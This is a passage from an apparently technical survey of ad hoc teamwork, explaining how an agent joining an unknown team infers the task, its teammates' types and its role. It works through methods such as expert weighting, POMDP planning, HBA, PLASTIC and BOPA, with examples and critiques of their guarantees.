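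A teammate with a longer memory reveals more about the task. Suppose it looks back two cycles, in which the newcomer bought a panel from B and then a motherboard from B. If the newcomer is replacing the monitor specialist, the teammate's best reply on average is a motherboard from B, worth −$13 over the two cycles against −$15 for a panel from B. If the newcomer is replacing the desktop specialist, the values are reversed and the teammate buys the panel. Because the teammate's reply to the same history depends on the task, the newcomer can infer the task from that reply. For a pair that has settled on supplier B, the experiment requires one cycle with two identical parts, a loss of $19.

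### One expert for each possible task

Melo and Sardinha's less computationally demanding method is based on prediction with expert advice, a branch of learning theory. Each possible task has an "expert", a small program built on the assumption that this task is the right one. The expert predicts the teammate's next action and recommends an action to the newcomer. Its loss at each step is the total probability it gave to actions the teammate didn't take, so the loss is 0 if the expert was certain and right, and 1 if it was certain and wrong.

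The agent gives each expert a weight of e^(−γL), where L is the expert's total loss and γ sets how heavily errors are penalised. With γ = 0.5, an expert that has made four more errors than another has e^(−2), or about 0.14, times its weight. The agent then averages the experts' advice by weight and chooses the combination of its own action and prediction that scores highest. Unlike a Bayesian agent, it never rules out a task. If a teammate assumed to be faultless does something that should be impossible under the true task, that task loses weight but can regain it.

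Melo and Sardinha work through the first two cycles for an agent that is actually replacing the desktop specialist. The agent buys a panel from supplier B, and its teammate buys one from supplier A. Melo and Sardinha assign a loss of 1 to the monitor-task expert and 0.5 to the desktop-task expert. These losses fit a teammate that starts with its own speciality and picks a supplier at random, but not the stated rule, which treats all actions as equally good before any history exists and so should give both experts a loss of 0.75.

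In the second cycle, both experts correctly predict that the teammate will buy a motherboard from B. The newcomer still buys a motherboard from A, because it chooses the best reply to the teammate's last purchase rather than to the one it expects now. The pair now has two motherboards and loses $21, even though the prediction was correct. If both kept to their rules, they would go back to buying two panels in the next cycle and alternate forever. The average profits that Melo and Sardinha report are far too high for this to have happened often, but the averages do not show what breaks the cycle.

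The method comes with a guarantee on its regret, the agent's total loss minus that of the best expert. After n steps with a given number of possible tasks, regret is at most

√( (n/2) × ln(number of tasks) ).

For 100 steps and two tasks, that is √(50 × 0.693), or about 5.9 more wrong predictions than the better expert. With 50 tasks it is about 14. The logarithm helps an agent with a long list of possible tasks, since 25 times as many tasks lead to less than two and a half times as many extra wrong predictions.

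The formula is right if the agent knows at the start how long it will run and sets γ to match. Melo and Sardinha state it for a γ that shrinks over time, which would make the guarantee hold at every step, but that claim is slightly too strong. Harvey, Liaw and colleagues (2020) proved in *Optimal anytime regret with two experts* that no method can keep regret below about 0.653 × √t at all times t, which is 6.5 at 100 steps. The known guarantee for this kind of weighting with a shrinking γ is √(t × ln(number of tasks)), or 8.3 at 100 steps. The difference doesn't matter much in practice. In the computer example, the agent made about 1.5 wrong predictions in 100 cycles, and so did a version that knew the task.

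A more serious limitation is that the bound counts prediction errors, and in the computer example an agent can make none and still be in the wrong role. The bound also compares the agent with the experts on the history that occurred. The teammate would have replied differently if the agent had acted differently, and the bound ignores profits the pair could have reached that way.

### Planning over the task and the recent past

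The second method models the whole problem as a POMDP. The state consists of the task and the last N pairs of actions. The agent sees the actions but not the task, so it needs a belief only about the task, which it updates by Bayes' rule after each reply.

In each step, the agent chooses both an action and a prediction of its teammate's action. With ℓ for the probability that the prediction is wrong and u for the expected payoff, its reward is

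(1 − ℓ) × u − ℓ × (largest payoff in the table, ignoring its sign).

The subtraction prevents an agent that expects to lose $20 from reducing the loss to nothing by deliberately predicting badly. When Melo and Sardinha rewarded only prediction, the agent predicted well but ignored the payoff, and when they rewarded only payoff, it earned well but predicted at random.

The advantage over the expert method is that the agent can plan around the teammate's reactions. If the teammate responds to the newcomer's last purchase, the newcomer can steer it. Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein (2009), in *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team*, had already studied this for a newcomer that knows the task. In their example, a pair earns 25 points a turn and could earn 40. If the newcomer switches straight to its part of the best outcome, the pair earns 0 on the next turn, because the teammate is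 still responding to the old action, and 40 from then on. If the newcomer takes a middle action first, the pair earns 10, then 33, then 40 from then on. Compared with earning 40 every turn, switching directly loses 40 points in total and using the middle action loses 37, so the middle action is the better choice.

In the computer example, no intermediate step would help, so a newcomer stuck in the wrong role has to buy the same part as its teammate once and take the loss. The teammate then switches parts, and the pair earns $6 a cycle instead of $4.

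Melo and Sardinha ran each agent 1,000 times, for 100 cycles each time. They compared their two methods with a planner that knew the task and with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method. The Q-learning agent started with no knowledge of tasks or teammates, but it did see the profits. History length is the N in the teammate's rule.

| Agent | Knows the task | Total profit, history length 1 | History length 2 | History length 3 |
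|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMDP agent | No | 571 | 571 | 572 |
| Expert weighting | No | 506 | 504 | 498 |
| Planner that knows the task | Yes | 523 | 531 | 541 |
| Q-learning | No, but sees profits | 427 | 273 | −113 |

Expert weighting scored what it would if each run settled at $4 or $6 by chance. With half the runs at each amount, the average total over 100 cycles would be about 500, and individual runs would fall about 100 above or below it. Melo and Sardinha report a spread of 112. Better knowledge of the task would not have helped, because both experts recommend the same reply to any purchase, so the agent acts the same way whichever one it follows.

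The POMDP agent's 571 is close to the 570 to 578 that one bad cycle and 99 good ones would total. The agent must have known its task to do this, because an agent with no information could not average more than $5 a cycle, halfway between 4 and 6, however well it planned. At history length 1 the teammate's replies contain no information about the task, so the agent must have learned it from the teammate's first purchase. This again suggests that the simulated teammate opened with its own speciality.

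The same reasoning exposes a gap in Melo and Sardinha's proof that the POMDP agent's average regret, relative to an agent that knows the task, falls to zero over time. They require only that the agent gives the true task some probability at the start, but the result also requires that the teammate's behaviour eventually separates the tasks. If the teammate's first purchase were random too, an agent at history length 1 would never learn anything, and across the two tasks it would always fall at least $1 a cycle short of an informed agent.

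### Why the planner that knew the task earned less

Oddly, the planner that knew the task earned $48 less than the agent that had to work it out. Melo and Sardinha attribute this to discounting. The planner valued rewards 5% less for each cycle it had to wait, whereas the table gives undiscounted totals. It tried to coordinate from the start, and did not always accept a bad cycle now to move the teammate to the better equilibrium. When they compared discounted profits at history length 3, the planner's were the highest.

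This must be partly right, since a planner that maximises one quantity need not win on another. But it cannot be the whole explanation at history length 1, because the POMDP agent used the same discount factor, 0.95, and still switched despite the initial cost. With that factor, staying at $4 a cycle for ever is worth 4 / 0.05 = 80. Switching costs between $16 and $22 for one cycle with identical parts, and the $6 a cycle from then on is worth 0.95 × 6 / 0.05 = 114, so switching is worth between 92 and 98. A planner that knew the task and solved the problem exactly would therefore have switched. Some other difference between the two programs must account for part of the gap, so the gap does not show that an agent does better for not knowing its task.

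The comparison with expert weighting is more reliable because its mechanism is clear. One agent follows its teammate and ends up wherever the first few purchases happen to lead, while the other chooses where to go, knowing that its teammate will follow.

### Larger problems

Looking ahead takes a lot of computation because the number of states grows rapidly with history length. In the computer example, each buyer has four possible purchases, so there are 16 possible pairs per cycle. With two tasks, the POMDP has 32 states at history length 1, 512 at length 2 and 8,192 at length 3. The same growth badly hurt Q-learning, which had to learn separately what to do after each history. It needed about 16 cycles to learn at history length 1 but about 90 at length 3, which left only about ten cycles to use what it had learned.

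Melo and Sardinha tested how both methods scale on tables of random payoffs between −300 and 500. When they raised the number of possible tasks from 5 to 50, performance showed no clear trend and planning time grew only modestly, so a newcomer can consider a longer list of candidate tasks with little extra planning. But the POMDP agent's planning time became unmanageable with more than four actions per agent, or with more than five agents with two actions each, while expert weighting still worked with up to 50 actions and up to 20 agents. Where both could run, the POMDP agent was only slightly ahead on these random tables, so Melo and Sardinha recommend expert weighting as the practical compromise in many cases.

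They also tested expert weighting, but not the POMDP agent, in a version of the pursuit game. Two predators chase a randomly moving prey on a five-by-five grid, where an agent that leaves on one side reappears on the opposite side. The predators catch the prey only if they stand in one particular arrangement with the prey between them. There are four such arrangements, each a separate task, and only the teammate knows which one is required.

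A single table of payoffs no longer describes the task, because the value of a move depends on where everybody is. Melo and Sardinha first solved the game separately for each of the four tasks, which gave them the long-run value of every pair of moves in every position. They used these values as a payoff table for each position, so the experts could work as before.

They compared their agent with one that knew the task and had only to coordinate. This second agent used a 2013 method by Samuel Barrett and others, a forerunner of the PLASTIC algorithms. It caught the prey less than 15 steps sooner on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. Q-learning did much worse. Melo and Sardinha attribute the disadvantage of not knowing the task to the period when the teammate is crossing the grid towards the prey. Many of its moves are then the same for all four arrangements, so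 their agent learns nothing from them. The moves that reveal the arrangement come late, when the predators are close to the prey and a wrong position means a missed capture.

### When the role and the language are unknown too

In the computer example, Melo and Sardinha use "task" for what is arguably a role. The company wants the same package whoever the newcomer has replaced, and the newcomer is uncertain only about who that was. Papers differ on where a task ends and a role begins. In *RecBayes*, a task specifies the compass direction from which each team member approaches its target. Grizou, Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Collaboration in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, call the same kind of assignment a role, which their agent identifies along with the task and the team's language.

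Their setting is again a pursuit game, on a seven-by-seven grid with joined edges and four predators. The task is the particular cell on which the predators have to surround the prey. Each predator's role is to cover the north, east, south or west side of the prey. A predator can see the prey only from one or two steps away, so whoever sees it broadcasts its position. Some teams give the prey's coordinates on the grid and others its position relative to the sender, and each team has its own words for the 49 cells. Actions and messages go wrong 20% of the time.

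The team drives the prey towards the capture cell by blocking it on some sides and leaving gaps on others. The northern predator moves in right behind the prey if it should go south, but stops two cells away to leave it room if it should go north. A predator's distance from the prey is therefore evidence about the capture cell, but only to an observer that knows which side the predator is supposed to cover, so the observer has to identify the task and the predator's role together.

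The newcomer starts with 1,000 hypotheses, one for each combination of ten capture cells, ten role assignments and ten languages. It updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule from two kinds of evidence. The teammates' movements support a hypothesis if predators with those roles and that capture cell would move that way. Their messages support it if they are consistent with each other in that language. For example, if two predators in different places send the same word, they would be reporting two different prey positions in a language that gives positions relative to the sender, but the same position in a language that uses grid coordinates.

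Grizou and colleagues kept planning simple so they could study identification separately. The newcomer averages the policies the missing predator would have followed under each hypothesis, weighting each policy by the probability of its hypothesis. Once it has found the right hypothesis, it acts as the missing predator would have.

The experiment consisted of 1,000 trials of 200 steps each, and the measure was the number of captures. When everybody could see the whole grid, no language was needed and the newcomer had only 100 hypotheses to choose from. The newcomer's team caught the prey about as often as the original team, with no statistically significant difference. A team with one predator moving at random almost never caught the prey, so the newcomer's moves mattered to the result.

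With limited sight and 1,000 hypotheses, the newcomer's team caught slightly fewer prey than the original team. Grizou and colleagues had not let the newcomer send messages, because a wrong message early on could mislead everyone. To measure the effect of this silence, they muted one member of an original team. That team's performance did not differ significantly from that of the newcomer's team, and a team with a member that neither sent nor understood messages did worse. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the newcomer's silence rather than from the time it needed to work out the task, its role and the language. It discarded most of the hypotheses within about 20 steps, though the calculations were slow until then.

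These results depend on a list that always contains the right answer and is very short compared with the full set of possibilities. This grid has 49 capture cells and 24 ways of assigning four roles, and 49 words can stand for 49 cells in more than 10^62 ways. Ten languages drawn at random give almost none of the words the same meaning, so a message or two will usually tell them apart. Two languages that differed in only a few words would be much harder to distinguish, and the newcomer might not notice its mistake until the prey reached a cell they name differently.

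## Recognising a known team from its actions

The newcomer at the heavy door could not see its teammate and had to judge it by whether the door opened. If the newcomer can see its teammate, it can learn from every move without pushing the door itself. A push, for example, is nine times as likely from the 90% team as from the 10% team. Much of the early work on recognising teams assumes that the newcomer sees the whole state and every teammate's action, knows the task and the rules of the environment, and is uncertain only about how its teammates behave.

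### Types

A type is a complete hypothesis about how a teammate behaves. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) treats it as a black-box program that takes everything that has happened so far and returns a probability for each action the teammate might take next. "Always walks to the nearest food" is a type. So is a learning algorithm, because what it has learned depends only on what has happened. Because a type also covers situations that have not yet come up, the newcomer can use it to plan ahead as well as to explain the past. An expert can write the types by hand, or a program can extract them from records of earlier games.

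The word comes from game theory, where John Harsanyi used it in 1967 for the private information that determines a player's payoffs and behaviour. Harsanyi's games had no states and no passage of time. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, added both. They call the result, which they first presented in 2013, a stochastic Bayesian game. Each step has three stages:

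1. Chance gives each player a type, and each player learns only its own.
2. Each player picks an action, with the probabilities that its type assigns after the history so far.
3. Each player receives a payoff, and the environment moves to a new state.

The game ends when the task is complete. In the simplest case, every player keeps the same type throughout. The newcomer knows the states, the actions and the rules, but not which types the others can have or how they are randomly assigned. It instead uses a list of hypothesised types and a belief about how likely each one is.

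Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's algorithm, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), picks the action with the highest expected value under that belief:

value of a = Σ belief(θ) × π(b | history, θ) × Q(a, b), where the sum runs over all types θ and all team actions b.

Q(a, b) is the payoff when the newcomer takes action a and the team takes b, plus the discounted value of playing as well as possible afterwards. In the original version, the agent keeps its belief fixed while looking ahead, so it places no value on what an action might reveal. In the matching game with a possible copier, for example, it would see no extra value in trying the second action to expose a copier. In the later version by Albrecht and colleagues, the agent updates its belief along every imagined future, so it counts the value of information.

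Some researchers define types more coarsely. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (2023) defines a type as a set of teammates that share the same best response. This ignores differences in behaviour that do not affect how to help, and lets an agent reuse a stored response with a new but similar teammate.

### When the belief becomes correct

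HBA normally updates its belief about the teammate's type by Bayes' rule. Albrecht and colleagues extended a 1993 theorem by Kalai and Lehrer to this setting. They showed that the newcomer's predictions of future play eventually become as accurate as if it knew the teammate's type, provided the teammate keeps one type and that type is on the newcomer's list with a nonzero initial probability.

However, an agent can predict a teammate's actions accurately without identifying its type. Albrecht and colleagues describe a teammate with two possible types, both of which cooperate as long as the newcomer does. When the newcomer defects, one type switches to permanent defection with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. If the newcomer always cooperates, the two types behave identically, so its belief about the teammate's type never changes. If it starts with even odds and the teammate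 switches after its first defection, the odds become 5 to 1 in favour of the type more likely to switch, and stay there because both types then always defect.

This example undermines Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's earlier argument, based on the 1993 theorem, that HBA would eventually know its teammates' types and therefore play optimally with a large class of them. The theorem guarantees only correct predictions of what will happen. An agent can remain wrong about how a teammate would respond to an action it never tries. The buyer in the computer shop, for example, could predict every purchase while stuck in the wrong role.

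Bayes' rule also fails if the teammate changes type. Suppose one type always plays A, another always plays B, and the teammate's type is picked at random at each step. Once both actions have appeared, each type has assigned probability zero to one of them, so both types have probability zero and the belief is undefined. Adding the probabilities that each type gave to the observed actions, instead of multiplying them, solves this case. Each type's total grows by one whenever its action appears, and the belief in each type approaches one half.

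Addition makes a different mistake with a teammate that never changes. Suppose the teammate always plays A, and the rival hypothesis is that it tosses a coin between A and B. The true type gains 1 point per step and the rival gains 0.5, so the belief in the true type settles at two-thirds however long the newcomer watches. Bayes' rule would take it to 1. Albrecht and colleagues proved that addition gives the right answer if, in the long run, the types stop acting at random and no two of them would take the same action.

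A sum that gives weight only to about the last ten steps can work well. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested one in level-based foraging, a game in which agents on a grid can collect a food item only if their combined skill levels are high enough. The teammate switched between four known behaviours every 10 to 20 steps. With the weighted sum, the newcomer was as efficient as a version of itself that always knew the current behaviour, and significantly more efficient than when it used Bayes' rule.

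A bad starting belief can make a newcomer do worse even if it soon identifies the right type. Albrecht and colleagues tested HBA on 78 repeated games with two players and two actions each, giving it ten possible types, one of them correct. HBA often identified the type within three to five rounds and usually within 20. Its long-term payoffs still depended on its starting belief, because its opening moves affected how the other player adapted to it. Planning further ahead reduced the effect of the starting belief in some cases and increased it in others. In 57 of the games the players disagreed about the best outcome, so the effect may be smaller in a team with a common goal.

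### Playing well with the wrong types

All these convergence results assume that the true type is on the list. If it isn't, a newcomer may still do well, depending on which of its predictions are wrong.

Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a teammate that alternates between left and right, starting with left. The newcomer completes the task by choosing the same side as the teammate at the same time. Suppose it considers two types of teammate, one that always chooses right and one that repeats "left, right, right". Each type is wrong about half the time, but both predict "right" on the second step, so the newcomer completes the task by then at the latest. If the only type it considers is one that repeats "right, left", it chooses the wrong side at every step but always expects to succeed. Albrecht and colleagues call a list of types critical if it can trap the newcomer in an endless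 loop of this kind.

For lists that are not critical, they proved several guarantees by comparing the newcomer with an ideal agent that knows all the types. If the newcomer never picks an action that the ideal agent would know to be hopeless, it has some chance of completing the task whenever the ideal agent does. If it only picks actions that the ideal agent might also pick, and neither agent considers how long the task takes, both complete it with the same probability. The strongest guarantee is that both are equally likely to finish within any given number of steps. It holds if the states can be grouped so that both agents move from group to group with the same probabilities. A designer can check these conditions in advance for teams whose behaviour is known, but a newcomer cannot check them while it works, because they refer to the true types.

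In one case from the foraging experiments, every hypothesis was wrong. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy put three agents and eight food items on a ten-by-ten grid. HBA assumed that its two teammates each followed one of four simple rules and could see the whole grid, but the teammates could see only part of it or were learning algorithms, and some changed behaviour at random. HBA still earned more than twice as much per time step as three learning algorithms without types, and more than three times as much when it used the weighted sum. It completed 83% of its tasks, compared with 73% to 75% for the others. HBA did well partly because the learning teammates had come to behave much like two of the four rules. Six people who played the same games completed every task. The best of them was more efficient than even a version of HBA that knew the correct types, so HBA's remaining weakness was partly in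 its planning.

### PLASTIC: types from past experience

HBA needs somebody to supply its types. In *Making Friends on the Fly*, Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2017) developed an agent that can also build types from its experience with earlier teams. Their method, PLASTIC ("Planning and Learning to Adapt Swiftly to Teammates to Improve Cooperation"), has two versions.

PLASTIC-Model stores a model of each kind of teammate, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Designers can write the models by hand, or the agent can learn them by watching teammates. In the pursuit experiments, the agent watched each past team for 50,000 steps and fitted a decision tree, a branching series of questions about things like the prey's position and the predator's last two moves. When the agent joins a team, it gives every model the same probability. After each step, it checks the probability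 each model gave to the teammates' actions and updates the models' probabilities accordingly.

PLASTIC-Model chooses its action by simulating many possible futures. For each simulation, it draws a model of the teammates at random according to its belief and uses it throughout, because changing models halfway could produce situations that none of them predicts. It then takes the action with the best average result. The search method, UCT, saves time by running more simulations for actions that have done well so far.

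PLASTIC-Policy is meant for environments that are too complicated to simulate accurately. For each past team, it stores a policy learned by playing with that team and a record of how the state changed from one moment to the next. With its current team, the agent searches each record for the moment most like the present one and compares what happened next in the two cases. The closer the match, the more probability it gives that past team. The agent can therefore work from positions alone when it cannot see its teammates' actions directly.

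PLASTIC-Policy then follows the policy for the most likely team, whereas PLASTIC-Model plans with a mixture of teammate models. If PLASTIC-Policy meets a new team, it uses the policy for the past team that looks most similar. It does not need to plan during the game but, unlike PLASTIC-Model, it cannot plan for a new mix of familiar teammates.

### A more forgiving update

Neither version uses Bayes' rule. Models learned from experience are imperfect, and under Bayes' rule a single action that a model considered impossible reduces its probability to zero for good. Barrett and colleagues use the polynomial weights algorithm instead, a relative of the expert weighting in Melo and Sardinha's computer shop:

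new belief ∝ (1 − η × loss) × old belief, where loss = 1 − the probability that the model gave to the observed action.

The symbol ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The constant η, which is at most 0.5, sets how fast the belief changes.

Suppose a newcomer initially considers two teams equally likely and η is 0.5. At each step, the true team's model gives the observed action a probability of 0.8, and the other team's model gives it 0.2. The losses are 0.2 and 0.8, so the update multiplies the true team's probability by 0.9 and the other team's by 0.6. The odds in favour of the true team grow by a factor of 1.5 per step and reach 7.6 to 1 after five steps. Under Bayes' rule, they would grow by a factor of 4 per step and reach 1,024 to 1.

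On the sixth step, a teammate takes an action that has probability 0 under the true team's model and 0.2 under the other model. Bayes' rule eliminates the true team, leaving the newcomer permanently certain that it has joined the other one. Under the slower rule, the factors are 0.5 for the true team and 0.6 for the other, so the odds in favour of the true team fall only from 7.6:1 to 6.3:1. Even if the other model had given the action probability 1, the odds would have fallen to 3.8:1, and two more ordinary steps would have more than made up the loss.

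This rule can converge to a wrong model when a teammate acts at random, even if the newcomer has the true model, although Barrett and colleagues state that it is then guaranteed to converge to the true one. Suppose a teammate takes one action 70% of the time and another 30%, and the newcomer has the correct model and a wrong one that always predicts the first action. With η at 0.5, the correct model's factor is 0.85 when the first action occurs and 0.65 when the second does. The wrong model's factors are 1 and 0.5. Over ten typical steps, the correct model's weight is multiplied by 0.088 and the wrong model's by 0.125, so the odds shift towards the wrong model by about 40%. Over a hundred steps, they shift towards it by a factor of about 33.

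This happens because the loss depends on the probability itself, so a model gets a lower loss if it exaggerates how predictable the teammate is. Bayes' rule would have eliminated the wrong model the first time the teammate took the second action. A designer therefore has to weigh the risk that a stored model contains false certainties against the risk that teammates really are random. Two of the four hand-written predators in the pursuit experiments acted partly at random, but PLASTIC-Model did nearly as well with them as an agent that knew the correct model.

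### Pursuit with teams written by students

In Barrett and colleagues' pursuit experiments, the prey moved at random and the score was the number of captures in 500 steps, averaged over 1,000 trials. They compared PLASTIC-Model with a newcomer that behaved exactly like the member it replaced, which in effect left the original team unchanged.

Barrett and colleagues first tested how much planning helps when the newcomer already knows which of the four hand-written behaviours its teammates follow. On a 20-by-20 grid with one kind of partly random teammate, the newcomer made 15.07 captures, compared with 6.12 for the original team. With the other kind, it made 14.47, compared with 2.60. On a five-by-five grid, the researchers could also compute the exact best response, which took 12 hours. With teammates that headed for the nearest free cell beside the prey, the best response made 92.82 captures.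 PLASTIC-Model made 91.68 and took less than ten seconds for a whole run.

Next, the newcomer had to work out which of the four behaviours its teammates were following. This reduced its performance only slightly. On the 20-by-20 grid, the gap between it and an agent that already knew the behaviour was statistically significant for only two of the four.

A harder test used 41 teams that students at Bar-Ilan University had written for two courses that never mentioned ad hoc teamwork. They were 29 teams from the 2011 course and the 12 best from the 2010 course. The newcomer at first had only the four hand-written models, none of which described the students' predators. With the 2011 teams on the large grid, it made 13.36 captures, compared with 9.97 for the original teams.

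Barrett and colleagues then gave it decision trees learned from the 2011 teams, in order to separate the sources of error. They list five conditions, from best to worst:

1. The newcomer had the team's actual program as its model.
2. It had only the tree learned from that team.
3. It had all 29 trees and had to find the right one.
4. It had the 28 trees learned from the other teams.
5. It copied the member it replaced.

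Every difference was statistically significant, but Barrett and colleagues say that learning a model and having to select one each caused only a modest loss. Using the 29 trees, the newcomer also did much better than by copying when it joined the 2010 teams, which it had never watched.

The newcomer's gain over copying is weak evidence of recognition, because it gained just as clearly when it already knew its teammates. The small loss between the second and third conditions is better evidence, since they differ only in whether the newcomer had to find the right tree. But an agent that planned with a fixed average of all 29 trees might also have lost little, and Barrett and colleagues did not test one.

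Sometimes a newcomer can watch its team before it joins. A hundred steps of observation are too few to learn a good decision tree from scratch, so TwoStageTransfer combines them with records of past teams. For each past team separately, it first finds the weight for that team's data that gives the best predictions of the current team. Then it adds the data sets one at a time, starting with the most useful, and chooses each weight again in combination with the data already included.

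TwoStageTransfer did better than three existing methods for transferring knowledge when it had 100 steps of data on the current team and 50,000 on each of the other 28. Without extensive data on the current team, the best results came from adding TwoStageTransfer's new model to the 28 stored ones. TwoStageTransfer did about as well after watching 10 steps as after 100, but significantly better after 1,000. Even 100 steps is a fifth of the length of the test, and a rescue robot might not have time to watch for that long.

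### Simulated soccer

The soccer experiments test recognition more directly, because they include an agent that did not try to recognise its team. In half field offence, attackers try to score within 50 seconds, without losing the ball to the defenders or letting it leave the defenders' half of the pitch. Barrett and colleagues used a small version with two attackers against two defenders and a full version with four against five. The teammates came from seven programs. Six were among the top eight in the 2013 RoboCup simulation league, and the seventh was a basic program that many teams in the league build on.

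PLASTIC-Policy had already trained for 100,000 episodes with each of the seven teams, although Barrett and colleagues call them "previously unknown". In each of 1,000 trials, the researchers placed it with a randomly chosen team for 25 episodes. They compared PLASTIC-Policy with four alternatives: a newcomer that was given the correct policy, one that picked a policy at random, one that used a single policy learned from all seven teams' data, and one that tried out policies and kept those that scored highest.

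PLASTIC-Policy soon scored as often as the newcomer that was given the correct policy. It beat the single all-round policy, which scored in 38.2% of episodes in the small game and 35.0% in the full game, from the start in the small game and from the third episode in the full one. Recognising the team therefore helped reliably, but only by a few percentage points. Every method scored in between about 34% and 44% of episodes in the small game and between 30% and 38% in the full one.

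The newcomer that tried out policies and learned from goals alone was far slower than PLASTIC-Policy, which could learn from every movement. The newcomer needed about 1,750 episodes to match the all-round policy in the small game and 12,000 to overtake it in the full game. Goals give little information about which policy is better. Telling a policy that scores 42% of the time from one that scores 38%, with a gap of two standard errors, takes about 1,200 episodes with each.

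After five episodes, PLASTIC-Policy rated the correct team likeliest 90% of the time, but in the small game that team's probability took more than 15 episodes to pass 0.9. This is partly because Barrett and colleagues set η to 0.1, which makes the update slow. At that setting, if one model gives each observed action a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, the odds between them take about 36 observations to reach 10 to 1. PLASTIC-Policy follows only the likeliest team's policy, so it could act correctly long before the correct team's probability was high.

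### Recognising sub-tasks and roles

A newcomer may not need to recognise the whole team if it can tell what each teammate is working on. In the role-based method of Genter, Agmon and Stone, the newcomer chooses a role that complements its teammates' roles. *ATSIS* (2019) notes that this work assumed the newcomer already knew each teammate's role.

*ATSIS*, short for "Ad Hoc Teamwork by Sub-task Inference and Selection", presents a method for working this out without a library of teams. The designer divides the task into separate sub-tasks, such as rescuing each of several victims. For each sub-task, the agent calculates the best actions for a single agent in a world where nobody else moves. If a teammate's last action was among the best for a sub-task, the agent counts that sub-task as one the teammate may be pursuing. A step to the north may fit two victims at once, so the agent keeps a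 belief about each teammate and combines them:

probability that somebody is pursuing sub-task k = 1 − Π (1 − probability that teammate j is pursuing k), where the product runs over all teammates j.

If three teammates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of going to a particular victim, the probability that at least one of them is going is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.72. The agent looks for a sub-task that is probably unattended, and if there are several, it prefers one for which it is better placed than its teammates. It then plans its moves with UCT. In pursuit experiments, this method was much faster than existing ones. It also performed better when the teammates did not fit any of the other methods' models.

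*ATSIS* describes the method as independent of teammate models, but the method still assumes that teammates take the most direct route to their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that some assumption about behaviour is unavoidable. This assumption fails whenever a teammate steps aside to avoid a collision, because the detour looks like progress towards something else. The method therefore has a setting for how strongly the agent relies on the assumption. At full reliance, one detour would rule out the teammate's real sub-task, just as one unexpected action rules out a team under Bayes' rule.

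The method also gives the newcomer less information than a type would. The newcomer may know that a teammate is heading for a particular victim, but not how that teammate would react if the newcomer went there too, so it cannot steer the teammate as the POMDP agent did in the computer shop. And some tasks cannot be divided into separate parts that one agent can take over.

do Carmo Alves, Shafipour Yourdshahi and colleagues (2023), in *On-line Estimators for Ad-hoc Task Execution*, combine types with sub-tasks. Their types have adjustable parameters, such as how far a teammate can see, so that one type can describe many slightly different teammates. For each teammate and each type, their algorithm, OEATE, keeps a set of guesses at the parameters. Each guess predicts which item the teammate will collect next. When the teammate finishes a job, OEATE checks the predictions, discards guesses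 that have repeatedly failed, and creates new ones partly from parameter values that succeeded before. A type becomes more probable as its guesses succeed more often.

In foraging and in a prey-capture game, OEATE generally estimated types and parameters more accurately than three earlier methods. Its advantage was clearest when there were many jobs to finish, since each finished job provides new evidence. Its main drawback is that a newcomer may have to wait for a teammate to finish a job before it learns much, whereas PLASTIC-Model learns from every step.

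do Carmo Alves and colleagues proved that OEATE finds the right type and parameters as the number of jobs grows without limit, but the proof assumes that any wrong combination makes only a limited number of correct predictions, however long the game lasts. Similar types easily break this condition. A teammate that goes to the nearest item and one that goes to the nearest item it can lift will choose the same target whenever the nearest item is light enough, and in a long game that can happen any number of times.

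## Recognising team and task when actions and states are hidden

HBA and PLASTIC-Model update their beliefs after every action a teammate takes, but a robot seldom knows what those actions are. An action in these models is a choice, such as "push" or "wait". If a person stands still in a corridor, a robot's camera does not show whether they chose to wait or tried to pass and found the way blocked. The camera also shows only that corridor, so the robot may know nothing about the rest of the team. ISR's *Human-robOt TeamS without PrecoOrdinaTion*, the Lisbon project that led to Ribeiro's trials with people and robots, adds that people may be unable to tell the robot what the task is, and that the work may produce no reward for the robot to learn from.

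The robot can still notice some changes around it, such as a box missing from its shelf or a colleague nearer the exit than before. Different teams and tasks make different changes likely, so these changes are evidence about both.

### When the newcomer sees the whole state

BOPA (Bayesian Online Prediction for Ad hoc teamwork), a method from 2021, does without the teammates' actions but still needs the full state. Its library holds one MDP for each team-task combination, with the team's policy folded into the transition probabilities. When the newcomer takes action a and the environment moves from state x to state y, it updates its belief in each combination k:

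new belief in k ∝ P_k(y | x, a) × old belief in k.

The newcomer that watched the heavy door was already using this rule, which does not include the reward function. If two tasks have the same rules, the newcomer can tell them apart only by how the team behaves when pursuing each one.

Ribeiro tested BOPA in Panic Buttons, a grid on which the agents must press all the buttons at the same time. The library contained three button layouts. The newcomer could see where its teammate was but did not know which layout was in use. With an optimal teammate, it needed 3.3 steps on a three-by-three grid and 5.8 on a five-by-five grid, against 2.7 and 5.3 for an agent that knew the layout. Having to work out the task therefore added about half a step on each grid.

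The number of extra steps rose when the teammate's moves were a poor guide to the task. On the larger grid, it was 1.8 with a teammate that skipped 30% of its moves. With a teammate that moved at random, the average rose from 86 steps to 169. The library had no model of either teammate, and a random walk towards the wrong button looks like evidence for the wrong layout.

PLASTIC-Policy worked in simulated soccer without seeing teammates' actions before BOPA did, although Ribeiro calls BOPA the first ad hoc teamwork algorithm that does not rely on seeing them. Unlike PLASTIC-Policy, BOPA uses explicit transition probabilities and treats both the team and the task as uncertain.

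To compare two models, BOPA has to look up the same two states in both, so all combinations must share one set of states. This rules out natural cases such as a robot in an abandoned power plant that might be helping a person either to explore unmapped rooms or to clean up toxic waste. A model of the first job records which rooms the pair has explored, and a model of the second records which rooms are dirty, so no state belongs to both. *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* adds that if tasks have visibly different states or rules, an agent that sees the full state can identify the task very easily. So when the agent sees the full state, the tasks either differ only in their goals or are easy to recognise.

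### One belief inside another

ATPO (Ad hoc Teamwork for Partially Observable environments; Ribeiro et al., 2023) works without access to the state or the teammates' actions. It uses one POMDP for each combination k, so the combinations can have different states. O_k(z | y, a) is the probability of observation z when action a has led to state y.
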